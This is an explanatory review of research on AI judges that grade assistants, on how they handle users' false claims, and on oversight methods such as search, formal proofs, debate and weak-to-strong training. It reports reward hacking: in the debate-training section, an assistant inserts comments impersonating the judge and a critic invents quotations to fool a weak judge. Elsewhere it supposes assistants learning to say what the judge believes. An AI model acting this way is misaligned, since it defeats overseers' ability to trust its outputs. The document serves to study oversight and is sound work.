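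That bound covers only the acceptance of correct replies. But to penalize agreement with a false premise, the judge must reject a reply that repeats the judge's own mistake. The near-zero gap averages over both kinds of verdict.

The judges may also have given up their answers easily because they had little confidence in them. Some of the disagreements were hardly errors. When asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, for example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the reference was "separationism". Other wrong answers were probably guesses. Lee and colleagues found that judges were more likely to resist a false reference when the question was about a fact that never changes or when the false answer was a famous name, which suggests that answers held with more confidence are harder to override. A judge that has learned a popular myth may therefore stick to it even when the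 reference contradicts it.

A better test would use false claims that the judge endorses every time it is asked, give the judge a correct premise label for each one, and count how often it rejects replies that agree with the user. Lee and colleagues' data can't be used for this test because they left out the false-premise questions from FreshQA, one of their four sources.

*Why LLMs Give In* shows that an assistant can give in to a false claim even when it has the right answer, so a judge might too. In half of the paper's trials, the assistant's instructions included the verified medical answer. This cut the rate of giving in to a false claim in the user's first message from 3.7% to 1.3%. When the user instead challenged an answer the assistant had already given, the rate fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The user isn't pressing the judge, so it may find the right answer easier to stick to, but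 it still reads the user's claim alongside that answer.

### Prompts without labels and labels with mistakes

Real users don't label their claims as true or false, so a developer who wants to train on real conversations has to find the claims and check them first. The three preference collections contain a little over two claims per example by the grader's count, or about 96,000 in all. At five minutes per claim, a person would need 8,000 hours to check them. Having a model write the labels is much cheaper, but the labels will include that model's mistakes.

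The developer could label a smaller set of prompts and hope that the assistant learns to check claims in general. The set would need both true and false claims, ideally in matched pairs like those of Wu and Wei. It would also need to include the kinds of mistakes that users make, and a model asked to invent plausible errors may miss many of them.

A few wrong labels do limited damage to the average reward. In the example with a thousand prompts, suppose the judge follows its labels perfectly and 2% of them are wrong, among true and false claims alike. An assistant that always gets the facts right would earn 980 points, and one that always agrees would earn 884. That is a lead of 96 points, compared with 20 under the judge that relied on its memory. But because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one, 18 of the 20 wrong labels would reward the assistant for contradicting a user who was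 right.

If errors in the reference answers share a pattern, the assistant may learn that pattern, as it can learn a judge's own misconceptions. A judge like GPT-5, which follows nearly any reference, would pass all the errors on. A judge like GPT-4o would reject some of them, since it accepted only about 60% of the SciQ replies that matched a plausible false reference. But it can do so only when it has knowledge that conflicts with the reference, and those are the claims where it least needed a reference.

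Labels also go out of date. If a user mentions a country's new prime minister, a label from the previous year may mark the claim as false, and the assistant would be rewarded for insisting on the old one. The judge will probably accept the outdated label. Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted false references least on fast-changing facts, presumably because they had weaker beliefs about them. Accepting the label helps when it is newer than the judge's training data but hurts when it is older, so a developer would have to keep rechecking labels for facts that can change.

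## Giving the judge a way to check the claim

A developer without reliable labels can have the judge check the user's claim as part of grading. In the simplest check, the judge answers the question itself before it scores the assistant's reply. More involved checks use a search engine, a calculation or a proof checker.

### Answering before grading

A judge that knows a fact but fails to use it when grading should do better if it first answers the question itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure in GPT-4, which could solve an elementary math problem when asked separately but accepted a wrong answer to it when grading.

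The researchers tested two remedies on ten maths questions, with two verdicts on each. Without either remedy, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 verdicts. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given its solution as a reference answer. Twenty verdicts from a model this old are weak evidence. But the researchers also saw GPT-4 copy the assistants' mistakes into its own working when given their answers, which would explain why solving separately worked better.

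Qwen3 4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers when merely told to recompute the result. Zhou found that a stricter version cut this to 1.2% on the same sample of 128 maths problems. The judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and could accept only a match. The assistant's answer stayed in view, but hiding it worked equally well. On all 1,319 test problems, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

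Zhou credits the judge's early commitment to an answer, but the rule that only a match counts also left the judge less room to reason its way to a wrong verdict. Extra computation may have helped too. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the assistant, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) with its reasoning mode on, while the ordinary judge could write up to 256.

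The check also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge using it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had climbed during training. The check kept the assistant from learning to fool the judge, but the assistant's accuracy at maths hardly changed.

### Why a true-or-false claim is the worst case

Zhou proves a limit on how many wrong answers such a judge can accept. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Therefore

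false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

where solve accuracy is the share of problems the judge solves among those the assistant got wrong. Qwen3 4B solved 93%, which puts the limit at 7%. The 72% under the recompute prompt is ten times higher, so the judge's working can't have been independent of the answer in front of it.

The judge that did work independently stayed well below the limit, because two solvers who both get a maths problem wrong often arrive at different numbers. If *q* is the chance that the judge's wrong answer is the same as the assistant's, then

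false-positive rate = (1 − solve accuracy) · q

Zhou's figures imply that *q* was about one in six.

A claim that can only be true or false removes this protection. Suppose the user says 1899, the assistant agrees, and the judge must first answer the question "Did the tower open in 1899?" A judge that gets this wrong answers yes, which always matches the assistant. So *q* is 1, and the false-positive rate equals the share of false claims that the judge marks as true. Zhou doesn't discuss false premises, but this result follows from the formula. In the thousand-prompt example, the judge recognized 25% of the false claims on unfamiliar topics. After answering first, it would still accept agreement with the other 75%.

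An open question should do less harm. A judge that doesn't know the answer to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" might guess 1887. It would then reject both agreement with the user's date of 1899 and the correction to 1889, so the two replies would get the same score and training would favour neither. The developer would need to hide both the reply and the user's date while the judge answers, because either could sway it. Even then, the method would fail on popular misconceptions, since the judge and the assistant would tend to give the same wrong answer.

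Answering first can also make a weak judge worse. In Zhou's coding experiment, where the judge picked its favourite of 16 programs, the judge–truth gap for Qwen3 8B fell from 38 to 23 points when it worked out its own solution first. For Qwen3 1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answers as references, grading improved on questions the judge had answered correctly and got worse on the rest. Answering first can therefore help a judge use a fact it already knows, but not one it never learned.

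### Letting the judge read a source

A judge that doesn't know a fact needs outside information to check a claim about it. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges and found that providing a source document raised their balanced accuracy from near chance to almost 0.8. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the lack of a document. The study is a preprint from a company, Hosho.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether other helpful-looking text could replace the source. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries for errors sentence by sentence, using four different sets of material.

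| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| A correct summary written by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article and the correct summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the correct summary along with the article eliminated 82% of the gain in precision, the share of the judge's complaints that were justified. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries instead of searching the article. Any summary leaves things out, so a true sentence can look unsupported because the other summary doesn't cover the same point.

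The result was the opposite for questions with a single right answer, where the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a background passage and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a right answer repeats it. A note saying that the tower opened in 1889 should therefore help a judge of false premises. A full sample reply written by an expert is riskier, because the judge might penalize an assistant for true remarks that the expert didn't make.

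The wrong source can be worse than none. In a question-answering test, the judge made 7.5 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 without a source, and 20.9 with passages that belonged to a different question. The judge didn't need much text, provided it was relevant. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, it found 98% as many errors as with the whole source.

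Earlier tests showed that answers can get worse when a model revises them to satisfy an uninformed judge. Giving that judge the source doesn't guarantee an improvement. In a question-answering test, feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised accuracy by about 1 point when it had the source, which is within the noise. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by 16 points when it had the source and lowered it by 7 points when it didn't.

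### From a user's question to a score

In those experiments, the researchers gave the judge the right document, but a judge of real conversations has to find one. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) review judges that gather evidence or run checks before giving a verdict. They compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges, though benchmarks built around people's preferences are a poor test of fact-finding.

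Suppose a user asks, "Why did Paris wait until 1899 to open the Eiffel Tower?" and the assistant replies with a story about construction trouble. A judge with access to a search engine could proceed in four steps:

1. **Extract the premise.** A model lists what the question takes for granted: the tower opened in 1899, and Paris had delayed the opening.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** The judge searches for the tower's opening date and finds pages that give 1889. It leaves 1899 out of the query, since including it could bring up pages that repeat the mistake.
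3. **Decide.** A model compares each premise with the pages and marks it true, false or unsettled. Here it marks the date false.
4. **Score the reply.** The judge rejects the story about construction trouble, which relies on the false date even if it never mentions it. It also rejects a reply that "corrects" the date to 1887, and accepts one that gives 1889 and says there was no ten-year wait.

The first three steps depend only on the user's message, so a developer can run them once per prompt and use the result, in effect a machine-written premise label, to score every reply.

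Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that starts from the replies instead. It splits each reply into separate facts, rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, searches the web for support, and then picks the better of the two replies. The researchers tested it on pairs of long factual replies after adding errors to one reply in each pair.

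With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right reply 63% of the time without the search system and 81% with it. With a more elaborate prompt, which also asked GPT-4o to write its own reply for comparison, the figures were 78% and 80%. The elaborate prompt alone produced most of the improvement, presumably because GPT-4o already knew many of the facts. Searching might help more with obscure claims. Human annotators picked the right reply 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

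A judge that checks only the facts in the reply can miss a false premise, because the reply may rely on the user's claim without stating it.

Rewards based on fact-checking have a related weakness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares several, including VeriScore, which extracts the claims in a reply and checks each against up to four retrieved passages. If the reward is the percentage of correct claims, a reply with nine true statements and one false date still earns 90%. The paper proposes a binary reward instead. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it, a verifier checks whether the reply contradicts the retrieved documents, so a reply could lose its whole reward because of one false date.

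Under either reward, though, an assistant could score well by ignoring the false premise, as it could with a judge that had only a reference answer. *Only Say What You Know* describes a version of VeriScore that also rewards detail and relevance, to discourage very short replies. A judge of false premises would need a more specific rule requiring the reply to correct the mistake.

### When the search finds no proof

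A judge also needs a rule for claims it finds no evidence about. If it penalizes only replies that contradict a document, it misses agreement with obscure false claims, but if it requires support for every claim, it penalizes agreement with poorly documented true ones.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that fact-checking models tend to reject what they can't prove. They gave the models premises taken from two sets of questions, so the models only had to decide whether each premise was true. Syn-QA2 contains questions built from Wikidata, such as which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Cancer-Myth contains questions that a patient or relative might ask, many built around a myth about cancer.

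With web search, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 93.7% of the false premises in Syn-QA2 and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. On Cancer-Myth it recognized 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Without any documents, it accepted about the same share of true premises, 74% in Syn-QA2 and 33% in Cancer-Myth. Turning on reasoning made it stricter, and with web search its acceptance of true premises on Cancer-Myth fell to 21%. The smaller models accepted fewer than half of the true premises in every test.

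These error rates would have very different effects in training. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 prompts contain a false claim. This proportion is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found false premises in about 13 of 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot. The table shows what three assistants would earn in this example if each reply got one point for fitting the checker's verdict and the checker made errors at the rates measured with web search.

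| What the assistant does | Points at the Syn-QA2 rates | Points at the Cancer-Myth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every claim | 693 | 283 |
| Agrees with true claims and corrects false ones | 780 | 375 |
| Disputes every claim | 307 | 717 |

At the Syn-QA2 rates, the accurate assistant scores 87 points higher than the one that always agrees, compared with 20 points higher under the judge that relied on its memory. At the Cancer-Myth rates, the highest-scoring assistant is one that contradicts every user, including the roughly 900 who were right.

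The prompt may have caused part of the problem. It allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, so the checker couldn't report that evidence was missing. Some questions in Cancer-Myth also include personal details, such as a nephew's diagnosis, that no search can confirm. A third label for unsettled claims would let the judge withhold the penalty in these cases, but agreement with a false claim would then also go unpenalized whenever the search failed to settle it.

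Judges seem to do better when they only have to decide whether a given source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three recent models agreed with human annotators on 80 to 95% of claims. One annotator marked 46 claims as unsupported, and Gemini 3 Flash marked all 46 as unsupported too. The researchers used Gemini's verdicts to balance the samples, so these figures don't show how often it would err on an ordinary mix of claims.

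Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could find the premise. If a model extracted 80% of the false premises in Syn-QA2 and then recognized 93.7% of those as false, it would catch about 75% overall. An assistant in training would still earn the reward for agreeing with the rest, and it might learn to word its agreement so that the judge doesn't notice it.

### Proofs and counterexamples

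Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write formal proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean can't check historical facts, such as when the Eiffel Tower was built, but it could help a judge catch an assistant that agrees with a user's false theorem.

Suppose a user claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards, and asks for a proof. The claim holds up to n = 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A short program would find this counterexample almost at once, and the judge could then penalize any reply that claims to prove it true for every n.

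For claims without such an easy counterexample, *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a four-stage process. A model picks out the final answer, then translates the problem and answer into a formal statement. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, and a program searches for a proof. If the search succeeds, the proof is strong evidence for the formal statement. If it fails, the claim may still be true, because the translation may be faulty or the search may have run out of time. A judge that treated every failed search as a refutation would make the same mistake as the fact-checkers that rejected whatever they couldn't prove. To show that a user's theorem is false, the judge needs a counterexample or a proof of the theorem's negation.

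Even a successful proof can mislead the judge if the claim was translated incorrectly. If a model translated the claim about n² + n + 41 so that it covered only numbers below 40, Lean could accept a proof and the judge would wrongly side with the user. *Magenta* (2026) has another model check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and *JURY-RL* (2026) includes a similar comparison in a system for training without answer keys. Both still depend on a model's judgment. In a long argument, the judge must also choose which steps to check. *FaithSieve* (2026) tries to address this by splitting proofs into small units.

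*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds automatic checks for mismatched numbers and for vacuous statements, such as those that Lean can prove only because their assumptions contradict each other. These checks caught errors that every AI judge in the study had missed. The checks can still miss a statement that covers fewer cases than the original, which the paper calls a common failure.

### Bad sources, private facts and open questions

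A search can also return false information. The judge that Findeis and colleagues built relies on the language model to assess the search results and does not separately check whether a website is reliable. If a popular myth appears on more pages than its correction, the search may reinforce the judge's error.

Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model answers questions from a passage that contains a plausible false answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 33% right, compared with 95% with the correct passage and 45% with no passage. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that trusts its source could make the same mistake. Requiring several sources might help, provided they didn't copy the claim from one another.

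A judge can't find some facts by searching, such as the details of a client's legal dispute. If it can't read the court record, it should treat the client's account as unverified. It can still reward a reply that asks for the relevant document or says which parts of the advice depend on the client's account.

A search on a contested claim finds plenty of evidence on both sides. A judge forced to choose between true and false may go with whichever study it reads first. It would do better to mark the claim as contested and use the studies to check whether the assistant describes the disagreement accurately.

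## Judges that know less than the assistant

When a judge has no label for a user's claim and can't settle it by searching, the assistant may still know whether it is true. The assistant may have learned from more text than the judge, or retained more of it. Getting that knowledge into the score is difficult.

A judge can be weaker than the assistant by being a smaller model, having a lower solve accuracy, or having access to less information, as when only the assistant has read a document. These don't always go together. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B graded better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used a small judge, but at the start of training the judge solved about as many maths problems as the assistant did. When a user makes a false claim, it matters more specifically whether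 the judge knows the fact in question.

Weaker judges are likely to be common. A developer training a new model will often use the previous generation as the judge, since nothing better is available yet. (Wang's experiments could not settle whether the assistant's lead does harm in itself or only the judge's lack of skill.)

### Rewarding what the judge would believe

Suppose the assistant knows that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, but the judge believes the user's claim that it opened in 1899. Training could teach the assistant to say what it knows or to say what the judge would believe. These two habits produce the same answer, and so the same reward, except when the judge is wrong. Then saying what the judge would believe earns more.

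Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts, they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. With an AI judge, the human simulator becomes a judge simulator, which reports what the AI judge would conclude.

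The problem arises only if a model can hold knowledge that its answers don't reflect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites several findings that it can. For example, a model's internal activity can predict whether a statement is true even when the text the model writes is misleading. Consistent with this, Pandey found that the same attention heads respond to a false claim whether or not the model then agrees with it.

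It is less clear how often training would produce a judge simulator. Predicting the judge's opinion on each claim takes detailed knowledge of the judge, and telling the truth may be easier to learn. But the assistant with the highest score in the thousand-prompt table only had to distinguish familiar topics from unfamiliar ones. A developer could find out whether training had produced a judge simulator only by testing the assistant on verified claims that the judge gets wrong.

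### One false claim before a judge

Researchers have proposed two main ways for a weak judge to draw on a stronger model's knowledge. Consultancy uses one stronger model and debate uses two. Suppose the judge has to decide whether the user was right that the tower opened in 1899. A consultancy would go like this:

1. The consultant, a model stronger than the judge, argues for one side. Here it says that the tower opened in 1899 for that year's world's fair.
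2. The judge asks a question, such as what the fair celebrated.
3. The consultant answers, and the two continue for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge decides whether the date is right.

In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant a side, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy the consultant chooses the side itself, which is closer to ordinary grading, where the judge reads an answer the assistant chose to give. Consultants can mislead by omission as well as by false statements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with people, many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

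A debate on the same claim gives the judge an opposing argument:

1. Two copies of the stronger model take opposite sides.
2. One says that the tower opened in 1899 for the world's fair. The other says that Paris held fairs in 1889 and 1900 but none in 1899, and that the tower was the entrance to the first.
3. Each replies to the other. The first might now say that the builders missed the 1889 fair and finished ten years late.
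4. The judge reads the exchange and decides.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In this example, the argument about the fairs would help a judge that knows when Paris held them but not when the tower opened. A judge that knows neither has only two confident accounts to choose between. In a maths debate, one side can point to a faulty line and the judge can recalculate it. In a dispute over a date, the judge may have nothing to check beyond the two models' conflicting claims.

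### Where debate helped and where it didn't

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

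Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant is assigned the wrong side half the time, so a judge that always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test.

On some of the tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read. Every judge except Gemma did better on these tasks with debate than when answering alone. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, so a developer who has a source should give it to the judge.

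On other text tasks, including the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability. Debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it than when answering alone. These tasks are closer to the case of a judge that lacks a fact, and the benefit was small at best, though all of these models are now old.

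Kenton and colleagues also had the stronger model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. On these text tasks it chose correctly 84% of the time. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Rad and colleagues' J would be near zero in that case, so a reward based on those verdicts would reinforce the consultant's wrong answers along with its right ones. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

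Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a model answer a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second copy of the model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with the answer and explained why it did so. The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

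| Assistant and judge | Solved alone: assistant / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B (code) | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B (code) | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
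| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B (code) | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Their false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

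Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles and still gained as much as judges that could solve far more, so low solve accuracy need not be an obstacle. Gemini could test the critic's objection against the worked examples in the puzzle. When a critic makes a factual claim such as "the tower opened in 1889", it probably knows more than the judge, which meets the first condition. But the second condition is hard to meet, because the judge can't test the date unless it knows something related.

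### Judges that start out wrong

A judge that shares the user's misconception has to change its mind, which may be harder than learning something it didn't know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for instance, is likely to accept false statements about how governments regulated them. Roughly half of the judges in each test started with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific statement.

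When people chose between two statements, their accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a single consultant, it was essentially unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. Debate helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement about 42% of the time.

The results for AI judges were much less encouraging. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Even after the debate, Gemini would have rewarded agreement with the false statement four times out of five.

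These judges weren't really ignorant, though. Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% right without an assigned belief, so the experiment partly measured how firmly it followed the instruction to hold one. A misconception learned in training could be easier or harder to correct than an assigned one. The tests without assigned beliefs avoid this problem. In those tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, whose drop from 85% to 79% could be chance.

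Letting several AI judges confer didn't solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude, when only one judge had the right answer, it gave that answer up 26% of the time. When only one judge had the wrong answer, it switched to the right one 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern, but with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel wasn't statistically clear.

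A judge may also defer to a stronger model simply because it expects that model to be right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew the model was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

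In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that relying on search is risky, although an AI judge might search differently.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The researchers suggest that many participants answered themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can raise overall accuracy without making anyone better at catching mistakes. A judge that used it would catch the false claims it already recognized and accept agreement with all the others, with or without a conversation.

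### Training an assistant against a critic

Those experiments measured verdicts but didn't use them for training. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to play both assistant and critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The assistant's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for bad formatting or exceeding a word limit. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

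Without a critic, the assistant learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The assistant began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

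(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. Two points is a modest gain, and the stability is probably worth more. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the assistant exploited the weaker judge even faster. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the assistant reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy with a critic alone.

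Worryingly, however, the critic in these runs mainly bluffed, inventing quotations from the assistant's solution or falsely claiming that the assistant had misread the problem. The weakened judge often believed it. When critiques could be any length, the critic won on almost every problem, even with the ordinary judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Debate also failed to beat the version without a critic when the critic was an existing model that wasn't trained alongside the assistant.

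These results don't carry over easily to users' false claims. The critic gets more reward when the judge rejects the assistant's answer, even if the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it attacked them just as it did without the instruction. In the thousand-prompt example, 900 users are right, and a critic trained this way would dispute their claims too. A judge without the facts might believe the critic, and the assistant could then learn to contradict users who were right.

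In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This removes the incentive to attack good answers, but it needs an answer key, and the critic learned slowly even with one. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, so the hard part was persuading the judge.

### Hints from a weaker model

A weaker model might still help if it doesn't have to decide who is right. Even without knowing the correct date, for example, it could prompt the assistant to check the date in the question. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) explore this idea by having a strong model revise its answer after a weak model comments on it.

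Comments from the smaller Phi-4-mini raised Phi-4 14B's score from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test. Qwen3 1.7B could solve only 40% of 60 competition maths problems by itself, but its comments raised Qwen3 8B's score on them from 71.7% to 75.0%.

The gain is measured against a strong model that answers once without revising, so part of it may come from having a second attempt, which also helped in Kumar and colleagues' instruction-following test. The gain was smallest on the science questions, which depend most on knowledge. Misleading comments did harm. When the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, most of the gain on the science questions disappeared or reversed.

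Jin and colleagues then train the strong model to answer as though it had received a helpful comment. They count a comment as helpful, and keep it, only if the revised answer is correct, which again requires an answer key.

A hint to check the date could help an assistant that knows the tower opened in 1889 but was about to defer to the user. It would not help an assistant that also believes the tower opened in 1899, and it gives the judge no new way to tell the two revised answers apart.

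### When the student outgrows the supervisor

Another approach is to train the assistant on the judge's flawed verdicts and hope it ends up more accurate than they are. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and found that the strong model could become more accurate than the weaker one without ever seeing the true labels.

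A student can only improve on its supervisor by disagreeing with it. If both have to call each claim true or false, then

student's accuracy = supervisor's accuracy + *d*₊ − *d*₋

where *d*₊ is the share of claims on which the student disagrees and is right, and *d*₋ the share on which it disagrees and is wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right about 60% of the claims. If the student correctly overrules it on 20% and wrongly on 5%, the student is right about 75%. A student that copied every label would stay at 60%. Later theoretical work, which Jin and colleagues cite, makes a related point by tying the possible gain to how poorly the student fits the supervisor's labels.

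Scattered errors did little damage when Lv and colleagues flipped rewards, and a student may also ignore scattered errors in its supervisor's labels. If the student already has a good idea of which claims are true, "label true claims as true" is a simpler rule than one that reproduces every error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a result from Burns and colleagues that supports this explanation. Their student was better at recovering the truth when it got extra training on unlabeled text related to the task before it saw the supervisor's labels.

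If the supervisor accepts every claim on topics it doesn't know, the errors follow a simple pattern. According to Jin and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues documented this kind of failure. The strong models behaved as intended on prompts where the weak supervisor had the relevant knowledge, but remained misaligned on the others. The highest-scoring assistant in the thousand-prompt table behaved similarly, correcting users only on topics the judge knew.

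Reinforcement learning may also leave an assistant less room to disagree with its judge than training on a fixed set of labels does. Training on labels can stop before the model has fitted the odd ones. During reinforcement learning, the assistant keeps writing new answers and getting higher scores for those that suit the judge's mistakes, so it has more opportunities to find those mistakes.

### Telling the assistant how reliable the judge is

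If the developer can describe a pattern in the judge's errors, the assistant might learn to attribute those errors to the judge instead of treating them as part of what makes an answer good. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this by adding a description of the evaluator to every prompt. During training, the description matches the evaluator that sets the reward. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any the assistant has encountered.

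In the experiment with one-digit sums, the description gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, from 50% to 150% during training. Accepting a wrong answer earned that percentage of the fixed reward for rejecting it. If the percentages were spread evenly over that range, accepting and rejecting would earn the same on average, so an assistant that didn't know the evaluator's suggestibility would have no reason to reject wrong answers. If it did know, it could learn to reject them for strict evaluators and accept them for suggestible ones.

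After training, the researchers described the evaluator as 0% suggestible. The table gives averages over nine runs with Qwen2.5 7B.

| Description during training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random, unrelated to the reward | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate | 21.6% | 73.8% |

(The first column seems to be a share of all prompts, including those where the user was right. For the untrained model, wrong agreements and correct verdicts add up to exactly 100%.)

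Accurate descriptions cut wrongful agreement by more than half on average. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

In this experiment, rejecting a mistake earned more reward than accepting it whenever the stated suggestibility was below 100%, so the assistant saw many cases in which the reward favoured the truth. An ignorant judge wouldn't provide that advantage. A developer with such a judge could try descriptions such as "this judge knows the topic well" and "this judge knows little about the topic", then describe a judge that knows everything. The assistant would have to generalize from topics where the judge is informed to topics where it never is. The developer would also need to know which topics the judge doesn't know well, and a judge that is confident in a misconception shows little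 sign of being wrong.

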